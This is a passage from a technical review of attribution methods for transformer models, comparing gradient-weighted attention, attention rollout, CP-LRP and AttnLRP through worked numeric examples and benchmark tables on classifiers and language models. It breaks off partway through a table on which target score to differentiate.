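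Comparing the evidence for two classes exposed an error in the training data. One ImageNet picture shows a bald eagle but is labeled "kite", and the model classifies it as a bald eagle. In the comparison, the eagle's white head counted as evidence for "kite". The researchers then looked through the training images for "kite" and found many bald eagles.

The two findings are compatible. Masking the highest-scoring tokens, as Barkan and colleagues did, tests whether a method finds the strongest evidence for a class, not whether it identifies evidence against that class. Signs do cause a problem in GAE's product, though. If two successive messages have entries of −0.2, their product is +0.04, so two harmful steps count as support.

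The boundary between positive and negative is also partly arbitrary. Many transformers, including BERT, add a fixed bias vector b to every value vector. Since attention weights sum to one, this adds b to the head's output, and a developer could move b to a later bias term without changing any prediction. But the gradient for each connection from position i includes gᵢ · b, so the move would change all these gradients and could change the heatmap. In head 1 of the invented review, the gradients for "awful", "film" and [SEP] were 4, −2 and 0.1. With b = (1, 1) added to the value vectors, they would be 7, 1 and 3.1, and their products with attention would be 1.4, 0.1 and 2.17. "Film" would no longer count against the label, and [SEP] would get the highest score.

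### Gradients inside the propagation

A proposal from April 2026 keeps rollout's product of proportions and uses gradients only to steer it. Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, first compute a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. This gives each patch a number dⱼ, and [CLS] gets 1. Each layer's attention, averaged over heads and with the identity added, is then multiplied by these numbers and normalised:

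$$T_{ij} = \frac{(A+I)_{ij}\,d_j}{\sum_k (A+I)_{ik}\,d_k}, \qquad R \leftarrow TR$$

If the [CLS] row of A + I is (1.2, 0.4, 0.4), ordinary normalisation gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). With d = (1, 1, 0.5), the row becomes (0.67, 0.22, 0.11), so less relevance reaches the last patch. Multiplying the target score by a positive constant leaves d unchanged, so the method does not depend on the scale of the output. However, errors in the Grad-CAM scores also affect this method. The patch with the lowest Grad-CAM score has d = 0, so no relevance can reach it or pass through it in any layer, even if the model stored useful information there.

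Jo and colleagues measured the model's confidence as they deleted the highest-scoring regions from an image, and again as they inserted those regions into an empty one. A good attribution method should give a low value for deletion and a high value for insertion. The table lists deletion first, then insertion, for three model sizes on 800 ImageNet images.

| Method | ViT-Tiny | ViT-Base | ViT-Large |
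|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.187 / 0.533 | 0.397 / 0.654 | 0.564 / 0.694 |
| Transformer attribution | 0.162 / 0.542 | 0.309 / 0.703 | 0.609 / 0.632 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.211 / 0.494 | 0.248 / 0.748 | 0.383 / 0.795 |
| LeGrad | 0.165 / 0.550 | 0.242 / 0.754 | 0.343 / 0.805 |
| Decision-aware propagation | 0.200 / 0.510 | 0.249 / 0.755 | 0.398 / 0.798 |

The method outperforms rollout by a wide margin on the two larger models but does worse on the smallest. It gains little over the Grad-CAM heatmap it starts from. Insertion improves by 0.007 on ViT-Base and 0.003 on ViT-Large, while deletion gets slightly worse on both. LeGrad does better than the method on five of the six measurements and worse by 0.001 on the other.

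An ablation by Jo and colleagues suggests the same. They ran ordinary rollout and multiplied only the final scores by the Grad-CAM values. Keeping only the top 10% of patches then preserved 62.9% of ViT-Base's original confidence, compared with 63.3% for the full method, which uses the gradients at every layer. The full method did much better only in how closely its heatmaps for intermediate layers resembled its final heatmap, which measures consistency, not faithfulness.

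## Relevance propagation rules made for attention layers, from 2022

Chefer, Gur and Wolf dropped LRP in 2021 because it took a lot of work to implement and barely changed their perturbation results. Wolf returned to it a year later as a co-author of *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022). Its method carries relevance all the way from the target score to the input instead of using it to weight attention maps, with new rules for the two parts of a transformer where the older ones fail. AttnLRP (2024) changed the attention rules again and extended LRP to large language models.

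### Where gradient times input loses relevance

In a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input gives the same scores as the basic LRP rule and conserves relevance. Ali and colleagues checked whether this also holds for the parts of a transformer and found that it does not hold in the attention heads or in layer normalisation.

Summed over all the inputs of a layer, gradient times input is the rate at which the target score changes when every input grows by the same proportion. If the token vectors entering a head grow by 1%, its value vectors also grow by 1%, which is all that conservation allows for. But the score that the softmax receives is a product of a query and a key, so it grows by about 2%, and the softmax shifts more weight to the tokens that already had the highest scores. This second effect appears as an extra term in the conservation equation for a head:

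$$\sum_j R(x_j) + \sum_i R(x'_i) = \sum_i R(o_i) + 2\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}_i(z_i, x)\cdot g_i$$

The vectors xⱼ supply the keys and values, the vectors x′ᵢ supply the queries, and zᵢ contains the scores before the softmax. The gradient at the output oᵢ is gᵢ. In self-attention, x and x′ are the same tokens. The covariance uses row i of the attention map as its probabilities, and it is unlikely to be zero because the scores are computed from the token vectors. Ali and colleagues state the equation for centred scores and vectors, but both extra terms in their derivation are covariances even without centring.

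Layer normalisation does more damage. It subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation, so enlarging them all by the same factor leaves the output almost unchanged. The relevance that gets through is

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.000001, one millionth of the relevance survives. Take the input (3, 1), which has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Normalisation turns it into (1, −1), and it would do the same to (5, 1). If the target score is twice the first output, the score is 2, but both gradients are practically zero and so are both attributions.

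Ali and colleagues found that the sum of the gradient-times-input scores was almost anticorrelated with the output of a model that classifies handwritten digits.

### Treating weights and normalisation as constants

Their repair is to treat the attention weights and the standard deviation as fixed numbers during the backward pass. A head then becomes a linear layer with the weights Aᵢⱼ, and the basic LRP rule applies to it:

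$$R(x_j) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij}\,x_j}{\sum_k A_{ik}\,x_k}\,R(o_i)$$

In the normalisation example, the first output becomes (x₁ − x₂)/2 once the standard deviation is fixed at 1. The target score then has gradients of 1 and −1. The attributions are 3 and −1, which add up to the target score of 2.

The same correction applies to a small attention head with a query of 1. Token 1 has a key of 1.1 and a value of 4, and token 2 has a key of 0 and a value of −4. The scores are 1.1 and 0, the softmax turns them into weights of about 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 3 − 1 = 2, which is also the target score. Ordinary gradient times input assigns 3 and −1 to the two values and 1.65 each to token 1's key and the query, for a total of 5.3. In a larger network, this head would get more than twice the relevance it should. Treating the attention weights as constants leaves only the 3 and the −1, which sum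 to the target score.

The repair takes one command per layer that stops the software from differentiating through the weights or the standard deviation. Running gradient times input on the modified network then gives the LRP scores. On SST-2 film reviews, this took 0.012 seconds per text, compared with 0.016 for GAE. The complaint that LRP is laborious therefore no longer applied. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

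CP-LRP assigns no relevance to queries and keys, so it cannot show when a word matters only because it draws attention to or away from other words.

### AttnLRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, argue that blocking queries and keys makes the scores less faithful, and they propose rules that let relevance through. Each output component oᵢₚ is a sum of products Aᵢⱼvⱼₚ. AttnLRP first divides its relevance among the products in proportion to their size, then splits each product's relevance equally between the weight and the value. An attention weight therefore receives

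$$R(A_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ij}\,v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip}}\,R(o_{ip})$$

The equal split follows from the Shapley value with a baseline of zero: setting either factor to zero removes the whole product, so both deserve the same credit. Relevance then has to pass backward through the softmax, for which the rule is

$$R(z_{ij}) = z_{ij}\Big(R(A_{ij}) - A_{ij}\sum_k R(A_{ik})\Big)$$

After that, each score's relevance splits equally between the query and the key. In the small head, the weights receive relevance of 1.5 and −0.5, as do the values. Token 1's score receives 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1), or about 0.82, and token 2's score receives 0.

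| Relevance in the small head | Gradient × input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1, value | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Token 1, key | 1.65 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Token 2, value | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Token 2, key | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query | 1.65 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Total (target score: 2) | 5.30 | 2 | 1.82 |

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that the softmax rule is gradient times input for that one step. The rule doesn't conserve relevance, and in the example 0.18 is missing. Achtibat and colleagues defend the loss by comparing it to a bias. They argue that a softmax over n zeros still outputs 1/n for each, so part of its output does not come from the input and should absorb some relevance.

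Forcing the softmax step to conserve relevance can produce enormous relevance values. Suppose a query–key score is 0 because contributions of 3 and −3 cancel. If the softmax step passes its relevance directly to the scores, as in Transformer attribution, this score may receive −0.5, and splitting that between the two contributions according to their shares of the sum means dividing by zero. When Achtibat and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model LLaMA 2, relevances reached the order of 10¹⁵, while those of AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4. They therefore left Transformer attribution out of their tests. The 2021 comparison that made LRP look unnecessary had thus tested a version with an unsuitable softmax rule.

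AttnLRP has a weakness when an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one token. The softmax gradient is then close to zero, so the queries and keys receive almost no relevance, even though they determined which token the head attended to. The values still receive relevance, but only half as much as under CP-LRP. Along a path through the values of three attention layers, AttnLRP therefore passes on one eighth as much relevance as CP-LRP.

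For a single target score, AttnLRP takes about as long as one backward pass. Storing every intermediate result takes a lot of memory, so the software can store only some and recompute the rest, using two forward passes and one backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues list memory use as growing with the square root of the number of layers, although elsewhere in the paper they say it grows logarithmically. Methods that suppress tokens one at a time need a forward pass per token but no extra memory. On four graphics processors with 40 GB each, such a method could handle the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 with a text of 4,096 tokens, but AttnLRP ran out of memory. AttnLRP also needed explicit attention maps, as GAE does.

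The first software for AttnLRP replaced the backward function of every layer. Arras and colleagues derive a simpler implementation that multiplies a modified gradient by the input. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which applies the rules to the graph of elementary operations that the differentiation software records, so developers don't have to rewrite each new architecture.

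### The relation to attention times gradient

CP-LRP and GAE compute nearly the same quantity inside a head. GAE's estimate for the message from j to i is Aᵢⱼ(gᵢ · vⱼ). CP-LRP assigns that message Aᵢⱼ(g̃ᵢ · vⱼ), where g̃ᵢ is the gradient with the later attention weights and normalisation factors held constant. The products in a row add up to gᵢ · oᵢ, which is the relevance of the head's output at position i, and those in a column add up to the relevance of the value vector at position j:

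$$\sum_i A_{ij}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}} = v_j\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial v_j}$$

AttnLRP gives each attention weight half the product of the weight and its gradient, where the gradient is again modified. In the small head, GAE's products and CP-LRP's relevances are 3 and −1, and AttnLRP gives the weights 1.5 and −0.5.

LRP passes the column sums down through the matrix that produced the values, adds the relevance from the residual connection, and continues to the next layer. GAE instead keeps the products as a map and multiplies it by the maps of other layers.

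| Route | GAE | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Attention maps only | Followed | Followed |
| Residual connections | Fixed weight of 1 | Followed | Followed |
| Queries and keys | In the gradient from later layers | Blocked | Followed |
| Feed-forward networks | In the gradient from later layers | Followed | Followed |
| Normalisation | Ordinary gradient | Held constant | Held constant |
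| Negative contributions | Removed | Kept | Kept |

In GAE, the feed-forward networks and the queries and keys of later layers affect only the size of a product, not how relevance moves between positions. CP-LRP also avoids the double counting that Cui and Fan found in GAE, because its backward pass starts from the target score and divides it at each step, never multiplying one layer's contribution by another's.

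Once GAE sets negative products to zero, the row and column sums no longer equal these relevances. The small head's row then adds up to 3 instead of 2, and token 2 appears irrelevant although it lowered the score by 1. The loss is more serious in BERT, where a normalisation step follows each attention step and its residual connection. With ordinary gradients, this makes the signed contributions of the heads, the residual connection and the biases cancel almost completely at every position. GAE hides the cancellation because it keeps only the positive products from the heads and gives the residual connection a fixed weight. Both LRP methods prevent the cancellation by holding the normalisation constant.

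### Tests on classifiers

Ali and colleagues compared CP-LRP with GAE on seven text datasets and two graph datasets. The text classifiers used word embeddings from BERT, and the graph classifiers were Graphormers, which are transformers for networks of connected nodes. Their main test starts from a text of "unknown" tokens, or an empty graph, and restores the original parts in order of their scores. They measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better. The table gives results for five of the nine datasets. BACE is a set of molecules, and the digits are images cut into irregular patches.

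| Method | IMDb | SST-2 | Hate in tweets | BACE | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.708 | 0.712 | 0.663 | 0.620 | 0.862 |
| Attention rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.659 | 0.653 | 0.358 |
| GAE | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.762 | 0.675 | 0.426 |
| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
| Constant attention weights only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| Constant normalisation only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
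| CP-LRP (both) | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

CP-LRP beat GAE on all nine datasets. Plain gradient times input, which does not conserve relevance, also beat GAE on six of them. Most of CP-LRP's improvement over gradient times input came from the normalisation rule. Using only the attention rule, which holds the attention weights constant, made little difference on several datasets and slightly lowered the result on IMDb and BACE.

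On the digits, GAE and rollout both did much worse than the last layer's attention alone. Both methods combine the layers by multiplication, which probably caused the problem, since the attention weights themselves were informative.

A second test removes the parts with the smallest absolute scores first and measures how much the logits change, so lower is better. On IMDb, CP-LRP got 0.65 and GAE 1.63. The test puts GAE at a disadvantage because GAE has no negative scores, so a word with a strong negative effect can get a score near zero and be removed early. But rollout has no negative scores either, and it did better than GAE, with 1.04.

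Achtibat and colleagues measured the area between the curves of the negative and positive perturbation tests, where a larger area means a better ranking. The methods they list include GAE, which they call gradient-weighted attention rollout. The table covers three image classifiers tested on ImageNet and a film review classifier, for which they trained one linear layer on top of LLaMA 2.

| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 | LLaMA 2, IMDb |
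|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 | −0.64 |
| GAE | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 | 1.61 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 | 1.72 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 | – |
| AttnLRP (with the γ-rule on images) | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 | 2.50 |

On images, nearly all of AttnLRP's lead comes from the γ-rule, an older LRP rule for linear layers that gives extra weight to positive contributions. With γ = 1, positive contributions count double, so contributions of 6 and −2 to an output of 4 become 12 and −2. Scaled to sum to 4, these give relevances of 4.8 and −0.8 instead of 6 and −2. The rule reduces the noise that builds up over many layers. Adding it to CP-LRP raises the score on ViT-B-16 by 3.53, and then switching to AttnLRP's attention rules adds only 0.13.

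Achtibat and colleagues chose the values of γ by searching over many combinations, which they acknowledge as a limitation, although they also tuned GAE by discarding outlying entries. On images, the test favours LRP because it removes single pixels, and LRP scores every pixel while GAE gives one score per patch.

### Tests on language models

The results on text generators are closer. Achtibat and colleagues had LLaMA 2 predict the next word in Wikipedia articles and again measured the area between the perturbation curves. They tested two other models, Mistral's language model Mixtral 8x7b and Google's encoder-decoder model Flan-T5-XL, on SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short texts in which people have marked the answers. For these models, they report how often the highest-scoring token lay in the marked answer and, in brackets, how well all positive scores overlapped with it.

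| Method | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −3.49 | 0.05 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.08) |
| GAE | 9.79 | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
| CP-LRP | 7.85 | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |

GAE beats CP-LRP on the Wikipedia test and finds the answer more often with both question-answering models. AttnLRP beats GAE by 1.14 on Wikipedia and by five percentage points on Mixtral, and ties with it on Flan-T5-XL. AttnLRP's advantage over GAE is clearer in the overlap, because GAE spreads low scores over much of the text. AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time, reached an overlap of 0.83 on Mixtral, higher than AttnLRP's. The SQuAD tests measure plausibility, since a model may rely on words outside the marked answer.

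The new attention rules are not enough to explain AttnLRP's lead over GAE. Achtibat and colleagues started with CP-LRP and replaced its rules one kind of layer at a time:

| Rules | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answer found |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP everywhere | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP in attention | 9.49 | 0.70 |
| Also in gated feed-forward layers | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| Also in the routing layers | – | 0.96 |
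| GAE, for comparison | 9.79 | 0.91 |

A gated feed-forward layer multiplies two transformed copies of its input. Mixtral also has routing layers, which use a softmax to weight the outputs of several feed-forward networks. When the new rules were applied only in attention, LRP was still slightly behind GAE on LLaMA 2 and far behind it on Mixtral. Ali and colleagues had not discussed gated or routing layers, so Achtibat and colleagues chose how CP-LRP would handle them. They treated one factor of each product as a constant, by analogy with the attention weights, and CP-LRP's results in this comparison also depend on that choice.

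The evidence that LRP improves on GAE is therefore strong for the classifiers and moderate for language models, where it comes from one paper by AttnLRP's developers.

### Disagreement over the attention rules

Other researchers have mostly used AttnLRP as a tool. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) averages AttnLRP's absolute scores over many examples to estimate which variables influence a forecast. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses its token scores to reduce false statements by models that read images and text. Neither paper compares AttnLRP with gradient-weighted attention.

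*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) disputes two of these rules. It first objects that the equal split of relevance between factors depends on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying 2 and 3 first gives 4 a relevance of 12, and 2 and 3 a relevance of 6 each. Multiplying 3 and 4 first gives 2 a relevance of 12, and 3 and 4 a relevance of 6 each. Both orders compute the same function, so the attributions should be the same too, a requirement known as implementation invariance.

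To test this on a network, they trained a small digit classifier whose attention has no softmax, so the order of its two matrix products doesn't affect the output. AttnLRP's scores for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79. In standard attention, the softmax between the products prevents this reordering, so the experiment shows a flaw in the principle but not how much that flaw distorts scores in ordinary transformers.

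Their other objection concerns the softmax rule. When all the scores in a row are similar, the attention weights are nearly equal and the gradient gives little information about which tokens matter, though removing one could still have a large effect. CP-LRP avoids the problem by skipping the softmax. You and colleagues compared both methods on BERT with leave-one-out scores. They masked one token at a time and recorded the change in the logit. The table also gives the area between the perturbation curves, where higher is again better.

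| Method | SST, correlation | SST, area | IMDb, correlation | IMDb, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out on the short SST texts, but the two methods are almost equal on IMDb. When You and colleagues skipped the softmax in only some of BERT's 12 layers, they gained most in the middle and later layers. They didn't include GAE.

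Leave-one-out is a doubtful standard for long texts. On IMDb, its ranking produced less than half the area of either LRP method. If a review calls a film both "awful" and "terrible", removing one word may change little because the other remains, so both get low leave-one-out scores. Removing both could reverse the decision. An attribution method that gives both words high scores would therefore correlate poorly with leave-one-out but do well on the perturbation test.

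## From one class score to a sequence of generated tokens

With a classifier, GAE differentiates one class score and reads the token scores from the [CLS] row. A text generator has no [CLS] token. It computes a new set of scores for every token it writes, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Applying gradient-weighted attention to a generator therefore requires decisions that a classifier doesn't, such as which row to read, which score to differentiate and how to combine the results for a whole answer.

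### Cross-attention and encoder-decoder models

*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* took a first step in 2021 with rules for models that have two stacks of layers, an encoder that processes the input, such as an English sentence, and a decoder that produces the output. Decoder positions attend to one another and, through cross-attention, to the encoder's final vectors. GAE keeps three relevance matrices: Rᵉᵉ among the encoder tokens, Rᵈᵈ among the decoder tokens, and Rᵈᵉ for the relevance of encoder tokens to decoder tokens. Rᵉᵉ and Rᵈᵈ start as identity matrices, and Rᵈᵉ starts at zero because no information from the encoder has reached the decoder yet.

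Encoder layers follow the usual update. A self-attention layer in the decoder updates two matrices,

$$R^{dd} \leftarrow R^{dd} + \bar A R^{dd}, \qquad R^{de} \leftarrow R^{de} + \bar A R^{de}$$

because decoder positions also pass on what they have already read from the encoder. A cross-attention layer then adds

$$R^{de} \leftarrow R^{de} + (\bar R^{dd})^{T} \bar A\, \bar R^{ee}$$

Here Ā is the gradient-weighted cross-attention map, with one row per decoder position and one column per encoder token. To get R̄, GAE subtracts the identity from R, divides each row by its sum and adds the identity back. Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced this step because multiplying by gradients makes everything in R except the identity very small. They wanted a token's own content and the content it had received from other tokens to count equally.

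Normalisation can change the result a great deal. Suppose an encoder has two tokens, and the rows of Rᵉᵉ without the identity are (0.01, 0.03) and (0, 0.02). Normalisation turns them into (0.25, 0.75) and (0, 1), and adding the identity back gives (1.25, 0.75) and (0, 2). If a decoder position has gradient-weighted attention of 0.4 and 0.1 to the two encoder positions, and the decoder's factor is 1, token 1 gets 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5 and token 2 gets 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Without normalisation, the scores would be 0.40 and 0.11. Giving the identity and the normalised rows equal weight is an assumption, much like the one half in attention rollout.

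The decoder factor has little effect in a text generator. Because it is transposed, it credits a position with what other positions read from the encoder after attending to that position. Under a causal mask, no earlier position can attend to the one that makes the prediction, so for that position the factor is a single number between 1 and 2. This number changes each layer's weight but not the ranking within a layer.

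Chefer, Gur and Wolf tested these rules on the object detector DETR. Each learned query in its decoder produces the box and class of one object, so row j of Rᵈᵉ is a heatmap for object j. They used the 5,000 validation images of MSCOCO and kept detections with a class probability above 50%. They turned each heatmap into a mask with Otsu's method, which chooses a cut-off from the distribution of values, and compared the masks with the annotated outlines. The table gives average precision in percent.

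| Method | Overall | Medium objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| LRP down to the last attention map | 4.7 | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| Last layer's attention | 5.6 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| Transformer attribution | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.4 |
| GAE | 13.1 | 14.4 | 24.6 |

GAE's lead is large, but every score is low. The benchmark normally requires a mask to overlap the true outline by at least 0.5, and Chefer, Gur and Wolf lowered this to 0.2. They report that GAE did only two to three times better than chance with a stricter threshold. They also left out small objects. Transformer attribution has no rule for cross-attention, so they gave it only the last cross-attention map. The result is good evidence that attribution methods for such models need rules for cross-attention, but weaker evidence for GAE's particular rules. Another limitation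 is that matching an outline tests plausibility.

DETR produces all its detections at once, so none serves as input for another. The 2021 paper names machine translation as a use of encoder-decoder models but doesn't test it. *AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) points out that Chefer, Gur and Wolf had evaluated their methods only on classification tasks.

### The row of the predicting position

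In a decoder-only model, the vector at the last position so far predicts the next token, so the readout row is that position's row. For a prompt of n tokens, this is row n for the first output token and row n + t − 1 for the t-th. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) also read attention flow at this position in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*.

An easy mistake is to read the output token's own row. The model generated that token before its position existed, so nothing at that position can have affected which token was generated. All the gradients in the row are therefore zero, and GAE returns a row of the identity matrix, with 1 for the token itself and 0 for everything else.

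Even in the correct row, GAE's score for the last token is hard to interpret, although that token often matters a great deal for the next one. In a classifier, the row belongs to [CLS], which stands for no word, so leaving out its score loses no information about the input words. In a generator, the row belongs to a real token. After "She moved to New", the model predicts "York" from the position of "New", and the score of "New" includes the 1 from the identity matrix. If the other scores are a few thousandths, the heatmap shows only "New". Subtracting the 1 leaves out what "New" contributed through its own residual connection, which is its most direct route to the prediction. Keeping the 1 doesn't measure that contribution either. LRP does measure it, because it follows relevance through the residual connections.

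Because of the causal mask, adding a token never changes the vectors at earlier positions, so a single forward pass over the prompt and the finished answer reproduces the attention maps of every decoding step.

### Credit for tokens the model wrote

At the third decoding step, the first two output tokens are part of the input and get scores like any other token. Suppose someone asks a model, "Which country is the Louvre in, and what is its capital?" and it answers, "France. Its capital is Paris." When the model generates "Paris", much of the credit may go to "France". But a reader who wants to know which part of the question led to "Paris" needs the credit to go to "Louvre".

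"Louvre" can affect "Paris" by two routes. First, attention can carry information from "Louvre" to later positions, including the position of "France". GAE follows this route, at least in principle. Second, "Louvre" led the model to write "France". If the question had named the Prado, the model would probably have written "Spain" and then "Madrid". No gradient flows through this second route, because the model picks one token from its vocabulary and looks up that token's embedding. The gradient at the step for "Paris" is therefore computed with "France" held fixed.

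One can let the credit stop at the generated tokens. The scores then explain each step given the text so far, but in a long answer they may show little of the prompt's influence. Leaving the generated tokens out of the heatmap doesn't solve this, because it only magnifies the credit that went directly to the prompt.

The alternative is to pass the credit on. If the scores at each step are shares that add up to one, then the traced shares of the prompt tokens are

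$$P_t = S_t + \sum_{s<t} D_{ts}\,P_s$$

where Sₜ contains the direct shares of the prompt tokens in output token t, and Dₜₛ is the share of the earlier output token s. Suppose "Paris" gets 0.2 from "capital" in the question, 0.1 from "Louvre" and 0.7 from "France", and that "France" got 0.8 from "Louvre" and 0.2 from "country". "Louvre" then has a traced share of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66 in "Paris", "capital" has 0.2 and "country" has 0.14.

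The formula assumes that the reasons for choosing a token are also the reasons it mattered later, which is not always true. If the prompt asks for full official names, the model may write "French Republic" instead of "France". The formula would then credit the request for official names with the word "Republic" and, through it, with "Paris", although the capital is the same under either name. Checking a traced score would require changing the prompt and generating the answer again.

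### Drift towards the first tokens

Attention rollout favours early tokens under a causal mask, as Abnar and Zuidema warned, and the effect grows with depth. In the earlier example of three tokens with equal attention, adding layers changes the scores at the last position as follows:

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
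| 24 | 0.998 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |

The first position can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. Each further layer moves more weight to earlier tokens, and none moves back. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that all the weight converges on the first token as the number of layers grows, in a network with causal attention, bounded weight matrices and no residual connections. After t layers, the share of token j is at most C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ, where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. This happens mainly because a softmax gives every available token a nonzero weight, so every position keeps some connection to the first. Restricting each position to a window of recent tokens slows the shift but doesn't stop it.

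Trained models don't behave like this. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) trace the difference to the residual connections. They give attention a weight of λₜ in layer t and the residual connection a weight of 1 − λₜ. Under their assumptions, the scores collapse onto the first token exactly when the sum of the λₜ grows without bound as layers are added. Rollout's constant weight of one half therefore always leads to collapse. They then estimated λₜ from the attention and residual branches of actual models, and compared the resulting scores with each position's influence, measured by gradients and by blanking out tokens. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between the scores and the measured influence was 0.09 with the estimated weights, compared with 0.62 for rollout without residual connections.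 Rollout with a fixed weight of one half did about as badly as the latter.

These profiles were often U-shaped, with tokens at the beginning and end having more influence than those in the middle. Some of the preference for early tokens is therefore real, and a correction that gave every position the same average score would also remove this part of the model's behaviour. The profiles are averages over many texts, so they don't show whether the scores for a single text are right.

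Metzger and colleagues propose such a correction for attention flow, meant to give every token the same score when all attention weights are equal. With equal weights in a decoder with at least two layers, the maximum flow from token m to the predicting position p is p − m + 1 times the common weight, so one could divide the flow by p − m + 1. But the divisor they print, 1 + (O − (n − m)) − m, simplifies to 1 + O − n, which is the same for every token m and so cannot change the ranking of tokens within a decoding step.

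The attention maps also favour the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes attention sinks, tokens that attract much of a head's attention although they probably mean little, and says the sink is usually the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) averaged attention over 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each and found that the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first in every layer except the bottom two. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces that model's sink to three interacting components, none of which is necessary in every model that has a sink.

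Gradient weighting should reduce the sink's score, because the gradient for an attention weight depends on the value vector. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that in LLaMA3-8B the first token has much smaller keys and values than other tokens. It still attracts attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries. The result should be similar to the invented review, where [SEP] received the most attention but almost no credit.

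Removing negative products can undo this. Many heads attend to the sink, so even small products add up. For example, a model might have 32 layers of 32 heads, with a sink product of 0.03 in half the heads of each layer and −0.03 in the other half. The sink's net contribution is then zero, but its GAE average is 0.015 per layer, and the single-layer terms add up to 0.48. A word with a product of 0.5 in ten heads gets 10 × 0.5/32 = 0.16.

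A low score for the sink may also conflict with a perturbation test. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* notes that removing the initial tokens badly damages a language model, because it removes a large part of the softmax denominator and shifts attention to the remaining tokens. The first-order estimate misses this effect because it holds the other weights fixed. When testing scores by deleting tokens, it is better to keep the first token, since deleting it would make the test measure damage to the attention mechanism as well as the loss of information.

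### Which score to differentiate

At each decoding step, the model assigns a logit to every item in its vocabulary. The target score can be the logit of one token, its log-probability, its probability or the difference between two logits. Let z_c be the logit of token c and p_c its probability. Its log-probability is z_c minus the logarithm of the sum of all exponentiated logits. Differentiating with respect to an attention map gives

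$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k = (1-p_c)\Big(\nabla z_c - \sum_{k\neq c} \frac{p_k}{1-p_c}\nabla z_k\Big)$$

The large bracket is the gradient of the chosen token minus the average gradient of its rivals, weighted by their probabilities. The factor in front, 1 − p_c, approaches zero as the model becomes certain of the chosen token. The gradient of the probability itself is the same expression multiplied by p_c.

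Suppose the prompt is "The capital city of France is", and the candidates for the next token are "Paris" with probability 0.6, "Lyon" with 0.3 and "a" with 0.1. One attention entry brings in information from "city", and the gradients of the logits with respect to this entry are 2 for "Paris", 1.8 for "Lyon" and 0 for "a". Another entry brings in information from "capital", and its gradients for the same three logits are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.

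| Target score | Gradient for "city" | Gradient for "capital" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Paris" | 2.0 | 0.5 |
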